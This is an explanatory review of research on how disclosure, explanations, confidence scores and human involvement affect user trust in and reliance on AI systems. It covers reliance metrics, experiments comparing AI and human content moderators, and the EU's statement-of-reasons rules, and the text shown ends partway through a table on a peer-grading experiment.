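# How transparency, interactive explanation and human involvement affect user trust in AI systems

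## What trust in an AI system is and how it is measured

Trust in an AI system is a user's attitude that the system will serve them well when they cannot fully check what it does. Social media companies use AI models to find and remove posts, and hospitals use them to identify suspected tumours on medical images. Hardly anyone affected by these decisions can inspect the model, so people judge it by what its designers let them see. This may include a notice that AI was used, a short reason for the decision, a button to appeal, or a statement that a human moderator also reviewed the case. Researchers test these features by showing groups of participants different versions of the same decision, then comparing how much each group trusts the system and how they use its output.

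Research on trust in automation is older than modern AI. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the first study centred on the subject to 1987. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought the scattered findings together, and much later work uses its vocabulary. It opens with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mill operators who trusted automation too little, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit.

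### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Other researchers had used the word to mean a belief, an intention or an act. To keep these apart, Lee and See used a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes their intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude in this model, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting, changing or rejecting the system's output.

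Trustworthiness is how reliably a system performs its task. Researchers measure it by comparing the system's answers with the correct ones. A tumour detector that gets 90 out of 100 scans right is equally trustworthy whether or not radiologists trust it.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the user's trust up the side. The area above the line is overtrust, which can lead to overreliance (accepting the output when it is wrong). The area below is distrust, which can lead to underreliance (rejecting the output when it is right).

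A person's trust can roughly match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See also consider resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a 60% accurate system almost as much as a 95% accurate one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. If a moderation model caught spam well but misread sarcasm, a user with high specificity would trust it only on spam.

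Lee and See also divide the information that trust can rest on into three kinds: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Wong and colleagues match these to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another, three qualities taken from a 1995 model of trust in organisations. The distinction is useful in practice because publishing an accuracy figure and explaining the algorithm give users different grounds for trust.

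### Two kinds of user and four things to show them

Experiments on trust in AI put participants in one of two positions. Some are affected by a decision or observe it, like a person whose post a platform has removed or a bystander who sees the removal notice. The platform has already acted, so they have no suggestion to accept or reject, but they can appeal, complain, leave or put up with it. Other participants make the decision themselves with AI advice, like a pathologist who sees a model's suggestion before signing the diagnosis. A researcher can observe their reliance on the advice case by case, and can score it if the researcher knows the right answers.

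The two positions need different tests of success. If an explanation satisfies everyone whose post was removed, including people whose posts broke no rule, it has raised trust but may also have deterred justified appeals. For the pathologist, the equivalent failure is a wrong diagnosis that she would have avoided working alone. A result from one position is weak evidence about the other, which is easy to overlook when both sets of studies report "trust" on similar questionnaires.

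Designers can offer either kind of user four things, which are often grouped together as "transparency". Disclosure tells people that an AI took part but not how it decided, as in "an automated system removed this post". An explanation gives information about why the system produced a particular output, for instance by highlighting the words that triggered the removal. A language model can also display a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it produces before its answer, which many readers will take for an explanation. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely the output is to be right. A chance to respond lets the user appeal, add context or correct the system, and when the user is also shown the basis of the decision, this is interactive transparency.

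Confidence scores have their own calibration problem. A score of 0.6 should mean that the prediction is right 60% of the time, and it may not. The usual check is the expected calibration error, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, apply to people's confidence in their own judgments. The researcher sorts N predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

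ECE = Σ (bin size / N) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.9 and only 70 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2 on those predictions. A user who relied on those scores would overtrust the model because the scores are too high.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Most studies measure trust by asking participants how much they agree with statements about the system. A common instrument is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, McGrath and colleagues tested it on contemporary AI applications in 2025 and built a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system. In Lee and See's chain, though, intending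 to rely on a system comes one step before actually relying on it.

Trust scores seem to predict only to a limited extent how much people rely on a system. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. It found the average correlation across people "quite low", meaning that people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of .425 between questionnaire scores and following an AI's advice, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores therefore account for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The link also depends on which dimension of trust is measured. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, trust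 in the system's competence was the only measured dimension that predicted reliance, and the effect was modest.

Lee and See give several reasons why people's reliance on a system may not match their trust in it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A heavy workload can also push people to rely on a system they doubt. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said AI was poor at mathematics and prone to making things up, but they still used it. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

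Self-confidence also affects whether people follow an AI's advice, and a trust questionnaire does not measure it. People weigh the AI's answer against their own, so an overconfident person may dismiss good advice from a system they rate highly, and an underconfident person may accept bad advice from a system they rate poorly. Ma and colleagues tested this by helping participants judge their own accuracy better. Those participants then rejected fewer correct suggestions but did not accept fewer wrong ones.

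A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one trust score for the whole system, but people rely on the system case by case. Someone can trust a system in general and still be right to reject a particular answer. People who tend to trust automation may even be better at monitoring it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which participants with a high general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the others. I would not rely heavily on a single old result that surprised the field, but it is a reason not to read a high trust score as a sign of carelessness.

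### The arithmetic of accepting advice

Behaviour needs careful reading too. Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a post breaks a rule. The AI is right with probability p. The user accepts its right answers at rate a and its wrong answers at rate b, so b is the rate of overreliance and 1 − a the rate of underreliance. With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer lands on the right one. It follows that:

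user's accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

share of all answers accepted = p·a + (1 − p)·b

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)·b / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Now suppose the designers add a persuasive explanation. Users accept right answers more often (a rises from 0.80 to 0.95) and wrong answers much more often (b rises from 0.50 to 0.95).

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
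|---|---|---|
| Answers the user accepts | 74% → 95% | 65% → 95% |
| User's accuracy | 74% → 77% | 65% → 50% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 13.5% → 20% | 38.5% → 50% |

Acceptance rises in both columns, so a researcher who recorded only acceptance would report a success for both systems. But with the weaker system, users' accuracy falls to the level of a coin toss. The change in accuracy is p times the rise in a, minus (1 − p) times the rise in b. In this example the two terms cancel at p = 0.75, so the same explanation with the same effect on users improves their accuracy when p is above 0.75 and reduces it when p is below.

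Even the gain from 74% to 77% is suspect, because after the explanation a equals b, so users no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They have moved closer to accepting every answer, which would have given them 80%. Users can do better than the AI alone only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones ((1 − p)·(1 − b) > p·(1 − a)). That requires a gap between a and b, which a general rise in trust does not create.

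The overall rate of appropriate reliance can rise without a clear improvement in how often people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

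Some researchers judge reliance by the AI's confidence instead of by whether its answer is correct. They count reliance as calibrated if users follow the AI more when its confidence is high. Ma and colleagues point out that confidence is only a proxy for correctness, and that several studies that improved calibration in this sense found no improvement in the final decisions.

### Counting changes of mind

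The rates a and b do not account for what the user would have done without the AI. A radiologist who misses a tumour, sees that the AI found none either and keeps her answer counts as overreliant under b, even though the AI had no effect on it.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set beside its rivals. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the user's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, since nobody can tell there whose judgment carried the day. Four remain:

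| User's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often users switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often users keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a user who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on each.

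A made-up example shows what RAIR and RSR add to other measures. Out of 100 posts, a moderator working alone classifies 70 correctly and the AI classifies 80 correctly. They disagree on 30 posts, of which the AI has 20 right and the moderator has 10 right. Suppose RAIR is 0.4 and RSR is 0.7. The moderator then switches to the AI's answer on 8 of the 20 posts where the AI is right and on 3 of the 10 where she is right, so she ends with 75 correct. Suppose that adding an explanation raises RAIR to 0.6 and lowers RSR to 0.3. She now corrects 12 errors and gives up 7 right answers, which again leaves her with 75 correct. A study that measured only accuracy would show no effect, even though the explanation made her more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The older measure, the overreliance rate, is misleading for a different reason. Before the explanation is added,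 she accepts 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, a rate of 65%, but on 10 of those 13 posts she had made the same mistake on her own.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern with real participants. RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case, and RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR and 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss in RSR.

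Researchers have only partly adopted these measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Even in this selected group, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR, while 16 reported plain accuracy. Eight counted how often users agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often users switched after seeing its advice, but neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. Twenty studies recruited laypeople, often for tasks outside their experience, so the results may not apply well to working radiologists or moderators.

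RAIR and RSR require users to give a first answer alone, but many real tools show the suggestion straight away. Committing to an answer first may make users defend it more, so a two-step experiment could understate automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots, because a long conversation has no single suggestion to accept or reject. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, addressed this by planting plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and checking how many remained in the final work of 77 participants, who solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, by now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers supplied the errors. They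 also logged clicks, scrolling and copying. Heavy overreliers pasted whole passages and skipped the first reading of the task; some hesitated over a false claim, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway. A score for the finished work would not have shown that hesitation. The personal and moral questions that people now bring to chatbots may also have no correct answer to score against, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. In such cases p cannot be calculated, and researchers have to return to recording whether people followed the advice and how they felt about it.

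## Whether an AI, a human or both made the decision

People told that an automated system removed a post may trust the decision either more or less than if a moderator had made it. Researchers usually explain this by the machine heuristic, an existing belief about machines that people apply to any AI they encounter. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) describe a positive version, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, and a negative version, that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments.

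When someone sees a removal notice and learns that an AI made the decision, the word "AI" brings to mind a belief about machines. They apply that belief to the system, and their trust in it rises or falls accordingly. They read the removed post closely and ask whether it broke the rule only afterwards, if at all. For example, someone who thinks machines are impartial starts by assuming that no moderator with a grudge was involved, while someone who thinks machines are literal-minded starts by suspecting that the system missed a joke.

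Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, made the heuristic part of a wider framework in 2020. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) summarises the framework as two routes by which people respond to an AI. On the cue route, something on the screen, such as the word "AI", triggers the heuristic. On the action route, using a feature of the system, such as a feedback box, changes how much control people feel they have.

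A dozen participants in *When the source is a bot*, a 2026 interview study of how people judge online information, assumed that Microsoft's Bing Chat was more objective than a person. One said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" The researchers saw no sign of this reasoning when participants used Google, where they scrolled through the results and chose between them. A machine ranks those results too, so people may hold this belief mainly about systems that generate an answer.

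A general belief about machines cannot by itself calibrate a person's trust in a particular system. If the label "AI" adds the same amount of trust however reliable the system is, the added trust has no resolution in Lee and See's sense. The label might still correct a general tendency to trust AI moderators too little or too much, but it would not help people distinguish reliable moderators from unreliable ones.

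### An experiment with three deciders

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, tested both routes on 676 people in the United States. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, the researchers told participants that they were helping to test a moderation system still in development. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw one of four social media posts with a decision about it. The researchers varied three features:

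- the decider, which was an AI, a human or both together
- the transparency, which was nothing, a list of words that indicate a violation, or the list plus a chance to suggest more words
- the decision, which was to flag the post or not to flag it

There were 18 versions, and each participant saw one. Participants then answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted the system, how well they felt they understood it, whether they agreed with the decision and what they believed about machines.

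Overall, participants trusted the AI as much as the human. They trusted the AI more when they thought of machines as accurate and objective, and less when they thought of them as unable to judge nuance. Ideas about the lack of human agency in automated decisions had little effect. Unitary's *Human vs. Machine*, a summary by a company that sells automated moderation, reports that trust was also higher when an AI and a human decided together and when participants saw the word list. Participants who could suggest words trusted the system more, which Molina and Sundar attribute to a greater sense of agency. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that people who added words to an AI's list trusted the AI as much as a human editor.

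An experiment of this size can miss moderate differences, so the finding that participants trusted the AI "as much as" the human calls for some caution. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 225 people judged each decider. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Among participants who could suggest words, about 75 people judged each decider, and the difference would have to be 0.46 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. That is about 0.7 of a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. Participants in this group could have trusted the AI noticeably less than the human without the study detecting it.

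The evidence for the two routes is also weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves. The researchers assigned the feedback option at random, so they can conclude that it raised trust. But they only measured people's beliefs about machines and their sense of agency by questionnaire, and people who already trusted the system may have come to believe that machines are accurate as a result. Some measures of the heuristic also overlap with trust. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a 2026 experiment, used seven items, including "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs." Anyone who agrees with that will probably also score high on a trust questionnaire, whatever they thought when they saw the label.

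Molina and Sundar wanted to know whether human involvement and user feedback could promote appropriate reliance on AI, but their design could not show this. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. Each participant also judged only one decision by an unfamiliar system, with no track record to judge it by. The feedback option raised trust even though the researchers had already fixed the system's decision, so the system had not become more trustworthy.

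The design could partly test calibration, because some participants saw a post flagged and others saw the same post left alone. If the post clearly broke the rule, the researchers could compare trust after a right decision with trust after a wrong one, although each combination of post and version had only about nine participants. Even a clear difference would show only that people notice an error in front of them. To find out whether people learn which system deserves trust, researchers would have to show each person a series of decisions by two systems, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%. They could then check whether people came to trust the more accurate system more, and whether they appealed mainly against the wrong decisions.

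### Who holds which belief

In a companion analysis, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar examined who applies each version of the heuristic. People who distrust other people tended to take the positive view of machines and to trust the AI's classification more. "Power users", people with a lot of experience in information technology, tended to take the negative view and trust it less. Conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, which the researchers suggest may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. *Factors related to user perceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)-based content moderation* (2023) also found that trust linked political ideology, familiarity with algorithms and acceptance of them to how people perceived AI moderation.

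The first of these findings is easy to understand, because if you expect a human moderator to be biased, a machine looks like an improvement even if you know nothing about it. But your trust then comes from your opinion of people, so you would trust a poor model just as much.

Penn State's account of the study contains two conflicting pieces of advice for designers. Molina suggests that platforms might emphasise strengths such as accuracy to people with a positive view of machines. Sundar says that people with too much faith in AI should hear about its limitations. Molina's proposal would raise trust among those who already trust AI most, which could produce overtrust if the system is mediocre. Sundar's advice is better for calibrating trust, but a platform would need to know how accurate its system is before deciding who trusts it too much.

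*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) also found both beliefs among 93 US Facebook users, who compared four deciders: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Thinking the algorithm impartial was evidently not enough to make people trust it, since 51% picked it as the most impartial but only 30% ranked it the most trustworthy, and 34% ranked it the least. The most common reason for ranking it most trustworthy was that it decides by logic, data and rules. Half of those who ranked it least trustworthy said that it lacks human ways of thinking.

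Of the people who found the algorithm most trustworthy, a quarter said their trust depended on it being built fairly, 11% wanted checks on its decisions, and 7% wanted to be able to appeal to a human.

The studies by Molina and Sundar and by Pan and colleagues were published before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People who now talk to chatbots every day may be less likely to complain that machines cannot follow nuance. The interviews about Bing Chat give some support for this, but they covered a few people looking for information, none of whom had had a post removed by a moderator.

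### Why the experiments disagree about AI moderators

Two more experiments compared deciders. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, built a simulated social network, where participants set up accounts, wrote posts and logged in at least twice a day for two days. On each day they came across one moderated comment, with a link to the harassment policy and a question about whether they agreed with the decision. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, asked people about the removal of hate speech. Alongside the earlier two, the results look inconsistent:

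| | Participants | Deciders | What they judged | How the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Sundar | 676 | AI, human, both | One post, on hate speech or suicidal ideation | As trusted as the human |
| Pan and colleagues | 93 | Algorithm, contractor, expert panel, user jury | Four divisive posts | Less legitimate than the expert panel |
| Ozanne and colleagues | 397 | Automated system, other users, no named source | Two comments over two days | Less trusted than other users, level with no named source |
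| Wang and Kim | 478 | AI, human, both | Removal of hate speech | As trusted as the others |

Part of the explanation is that each study compared the AI with a different alternative, as Unitary points out. Participants can imagine a "human moderator" as anyone, but Pan and colleagues specified who the human deciders were, and this affected the results. Participants rated their satisfaction with how each decider handled the case, their trust in it, its fairness, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The five ratings were added into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. The expert panel scored 1.81 points above the algorithm. The contractor scored 0.78 above it, but the standard error was 0.60, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in the contractor's favour to 0.4 in the algorithm's. The study therefore leaves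 open whether people prefer an algorithm to a contractor, the kind of human who does most commercial moderation.

Of the participants who ranked the contractor least trustworthy, 61% mentioned the bias of a single person and 39% thought that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda. Across the whole sample, 42% said in some form that groups make more trustworthy or impartial moderators than individuals. An AI will compare well with the "human" in an experiment if participants imagine one tired employee, but badly if they imagine a committee of specialists.

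The studies seem to contradict each other on decisions made by ordinary users. In Ozanne and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the automated system less than they trusted other users. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a jury of users scored only 0.13 points higher than the algorithm, well within the standard error of 0.62.

Users' role may explain this. Ozanne and colleagues described users as having flagged a comment, which is a complaint. Pan and colleagues put users in charge of the decision, and 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

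Ozanne and colleagues used some comments that were plainly harsh and some that were ambiguous. Participants saw the automated system as less accountable, meaning less likely to act in users' interests, only when the comment was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that people will defer to a machine in clear cases, but that unclear ones revive their doubts about its errors and about whose values it reflects. Of all the results in these four experiments, this comes closest to calibration, since people doubted the machine most where they had reason to expect mistakes. However, it concerns accountability rather than trust, and the system was fictional, so nobody can check whether the doubts matched its error rate.

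Pan and colleagues tested only hard cases. They collected 58 Facebook posts that might count as incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation, asked 56 people whether each should be removed, and kept nine that divided opinion. An algorithm that removes obvious spam may meet much less resistance than their results suggest.

On posts like these, participants' opinions of the outcome affected legitimacy scores more than who made the decision. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement with the decision added 1.87 points to the score, about as much as replacing the algorithm with the expert panel. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 7.4 points. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores. It raised scores by a similar amount for every decider, so it does not explain why people preferred one to another. But it makes the effect of a label hard to detect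 in a small study, because most of the variation comes from factors other than the label.

Bystanders who have read a post have some evidence about the right answer, so they can reasonably trust a decider less after what looks like a mistake. This need not be bias, even though Pan and colleagues chose at random whether each post stayed up, which made all four deciders equally good. But when people's own judgment is poor, or when they disagree so evenly that any decision will look like a mistake to many of them, a platform can lose trust without becoming less reliable.

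Wang and Kim found no difference in trust or acceptance between decisions made by an AI, a human or both together. The study had roughly 160 people per decider, assuming an even split, so it could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Joint decisions had an advantage over human ones only when they came with an explanation and concerned hate speech against Muslims rather than homosexuals. This gives only conditional support to Molina and Sundar's finding that people trust an AI and a human more when they decide together. These results don't show whether a human reviewer improves the decisions.

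### What users do after a removal

All of these participants were bystanders, and people who have just had a post removed may react differently. Zhou and colleagues studied such people using 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, which involved 9.3 million users between January 2021 and December 2025. They used usernames to sort moderators into bots, shared team accounts and personal accounts, and presumed that humans ran the personal accounts.

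They then gave each user a withdrawal score between 0 and 1, based on how far posting fell after the removal. The score passes 0.5 when posting drops to about a sixth of its earlier level. A resistance score, also between 0 and 1, reflects how often moderators had to act against the user again. Compliance is what remains:

compliance = (1 − withdrawal) · (1 − resistance)

Average withdrawal was 0.072 lower after removals by bots than after removals by personal accounts, and 0.085 lower than after removals by team accounts. Compliance was higher after bot removals, by 0.045 and 0.078 respectively. Zhou and colleagues call this an "impersonality advantage" and suggest that users may see a bot as applying a rule but a person as judging them. They also suggest that team accounts did worst because users cannot tell whether a human is behind them and feel unable to appeal.

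However, the bots handled easier cases. About 55% of their removals concerned account issues, such as an account that was too new or had too little karma (Reddit's reputation points), compared with 15% of removals by personal accounts and 18% by teams. A user whose account is too new only has to wait, and then counts as compliant without having changed anything. New users also have little earlier activity, so their activity can't fall much. Harmful or illegal content made up 0.5% of bot removals but 7% of team removals.

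Zhou and colleagues report that the difference between bots and humans appears for every type of violation and is larger for harmful content, so the mix of violation types cannot fully explain it. But within each type, bots may still catch the obvious violations and leave the arguable ones to people. The study is observational and cannot rule this out. Many of the bots may also be simple programs that check an account's age, which is far from an AI judging hate speech. Compliance is also different from trust, since a user may comply with a bot because arguing with it seems pointless. The data do show that users are not generally more likely to leave when the moderator is visibly automated.

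### When disclosure lowers trust

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell affected users about any use of automated moderation, as Unitary notes. Withholding this information may not preserve users' trust anyway. Ozanne and colleagues' participants trusted an unnamed moderator no more than an automated one, perhaps because they assumed that a machine was responsible.

Disclosure reduces trust more clearly when people admit to using AI in their own work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on professors, analysts, managers, investment funds and others who disclosed that they had used AI. Audiences trusted them less than those who disclosed nothing, which the researchers attribute to a sense that using AI in this way is not quite legitimate. The loss was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who viewed technology favourably or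 believed AI to be accurate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves.

These experiments measured trust in a person who used AI, whereas the moderation studies measured trust in the system or the process. A student who learns that a professor graded with AI may think less of the professor's effort without objecting to the grade. A removal notice involves no such relationship, so Schilke and Reimann's results do not imply that labelling a moderation system as AI will lower trust in it by the same amount, or at all.

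The task also affects how people respond. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, a 2023 US survey experiment, compared several uses of AI, including military drones. Respondents trusted and supported AI least when it replaced human judgment in social media moderation. They were judging a general description rather than a specific post or decision, and ready-made beliefs have the most influence in that situation. Molina and Sundar's participants, who saw a particular decision, trusted the AI as much as a human.

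Users may be right to lose trust after learning that an AI made a decision. If they had assumed that a careful person read their post, but a weak model scanned it, they had trusted the decision too much, and the loss made their trust more accurate. If the model was better than the person they imagined, the same loss made their trust less accurate. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to tell users about AI systems of different known accuracy and see whether trust falls more for the worse ones. None of the experiments described here did this.

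An AI system can also influence people when the AI label works against it. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* compared a control group with people whose conversations were labelled as being with an AI or with a human. According to its full title, the chatbots worked "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

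## Explaining moderation decisions to the people they affect

Users who see a label such as "removed by an automated system" learn who made a decision but not why. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

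These people had lost a post of their own, unlike the bystanders in most moderation experiments, so their answers carry some weight. But the answers don't prove that explanations made the difference, because removals that are easy to explain may also be hard to dispute. If someone forgot a required tag in a title, a moderator can explain the problem in one line, but the user would have little to argue about even without the explanation.

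### What a removal notice can contain

Suppose a woman posts several sentences about her family, including "I'll kill my brother if he eats my leftovers again", and the platform removes the post as a threat. If the notice names only the rule against threats, she has to guess which sentence the platform objected to. If the notice also quotes the sentence, she can see that the platform took a joke literally and can say so in an appeal.

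In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, lists the required contents. Each part helps the user judge something different:

| Part of the statement | What the user can judge | What the user still can't tell |
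|---|---|---|
| The restriction, with its territory and duration where relevant | How much she has lost | Why she lost it |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Whether the platform read the right passage and understood it | Whether those facts really led to the removal |
| Whether the platform used automated means | What kind of mistake to suspect | How often the system makes it |
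| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | Whether the rule covers her post | Whether the platform applies the rule to everyone |
| The options for redress | Where and how to object | How often objections succeed |

The reason given for a moderation decision is useful only if it is specific. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one participant complained that the category "inappropriate" needed far more structure, because users will insist that their post was fine. Sending users to generic community guidelines has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gonçalves and colleagues in which this made moderation seem less fair, while transparent explanations improved trust.

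A precise legal ground can be just as hard to use. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) examines how people report illegal posts, which requires them to match a post to a law, and cites evidence that most users lack the legal knowledge to do this properly. The woman with the leftovers would face the same problem if her notice cited only a section of the criminal code. She would also need to know why her post falls under that section.

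Explanations also differ in faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what produced the output. A classifier might have removed her post because of the word "kill", or because her account resembled accounts the platform had banned. A template could give "threats" as the reason in both cases. Sekwenz and colleagues mention work that uses language models to generate statements of reasons. This makes unfaithful explanations harder to spot, because a model that writes the statement after the decision can produce a fluent and plausible reason whatever triggered the removal. The user can check whether the stated reason fits her post, but she can't tell whether it led to the removal.

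### What the EU's database of reasons can reveal

According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), the duty to give reasons has applied to the largest platforms (those with more than 45 million users in the EU) since 25 August 2023 and to smaller ones since 17 February 2024. Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes this database as revolutionary compared with audits and periodic reports, because platforms have to keep adding individual decisions to it.

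*Record Sufficiency* notes that studies of the database have found large differences between platforms in what they submit. Platforms host different content and enforce different rules, and some may take more care over the form, so these differences do not necessarily show which platforms explain themselves better.

The database is also a limited test of the statements. Platforms report their own actions, as the full title of *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) indicates. They remove personal data before submitting an entry, so outsiders generally can't compare a stated reason with the post it concerns. A researcher can count how many entries include a ground or mention automation. But a platform that attached the same stock sentence to every removal could still fill in every field, and its users might learn almost nothing. To find out whether a statement helped its recipient, researchers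 would have to ask that person or check whether wrongly moderated users appealed more often than others.

Under Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make certain decisions about someone, that person can ask it to explain what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a social network to tell users whether it used automation in a moderation decision, which is much closer to disclosure than to an account of how the system reached its result.

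### Whether more explanation brings more trust

Bystanders in Molina and Sundar's experiment trusted a moderation system more when they saw its list of forbidden words, but later evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In Wang and Kim's experiment, an explanation gave joint human-AI decisions an advantage over human decisions only for hate speech against Muslims.

The study had 478 participants across three deciders, two explanation conditions and two target groups, so only about 40 people would have seen each combination if they were split evenly. Comparing two groups of 40 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, which is fairly large. With groups this small, an effect that appears for one target group but not the other may be due to chance. The study could also easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't establish that explanations are useless.

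Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested how the amount of explanation affects trust, using grades instead of content removals. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor announced a statistical correction, then became upset again when he published the original and adjusted grades side by side.

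To test this properly, Kizilcec ran an experiment in an online course where students graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, generous and unreliable graders. Each student had also graded their own essay, so Kizilcec knew roughly what grade they expected. He randomly assigned 103 students to one of three messages:

- 39 read a single sentence presenting the final grade as the grade they had received from their peers.
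- 34 read that the algorithm had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy, with a short description of the statistical method.
- 30 read the same description and also saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

The students then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

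| Message | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Description of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Description plus individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

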